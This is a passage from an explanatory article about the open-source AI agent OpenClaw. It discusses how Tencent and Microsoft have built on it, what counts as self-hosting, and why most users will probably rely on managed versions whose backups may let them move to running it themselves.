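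Large companies may bring OpenClaw to far more people. According to United Nations University, Tencent announced products in March that are built on OpenClaw and work with WeChat, so users could talk to an agent in an app they already have. Microsoft's chief executive compared OpenClaw to a virus in February, but by May the company was testing ClawPilot, a desktop program based on it. ClawPilot was for internal use, so it is not yet evidence about the public. Without user numbers for either company, we can't tell how many ordinary people already use OpenClaw under another name.

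Whether these count as self-hosted depends on who controls the machine. A rented server counts if the person renting it can change the software, read the files and move them elsewhere. KiloClaw and Tencent's services don't count, at least where the company runs the Gateway, even though the code is open. The university's sandbox is self-hosted only for the university, because everyone else signs in to a service it runs. ClawPilot would be a borderline case if it ran on the user's own PC while Microsoft controlled its settings and updates.

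By that definition, self-hosting will probably remain a minority choice, for people who enjoy running their own systems or live with someone who does. The versions of OpenClaw most likely to work for Steinberger's mother are those that somebody else maintains. Their users give up some, but not necessarily all, of the ownership promised in the release post. Since the software is the same, a customer who outgrows a managed service or dislikes its new prices may be able to switch to running the agent themselves. OpenClaw added full backups in version 2026.10.1, so it is worth asking a managed service whether customers can download one and restore it on their own computer.
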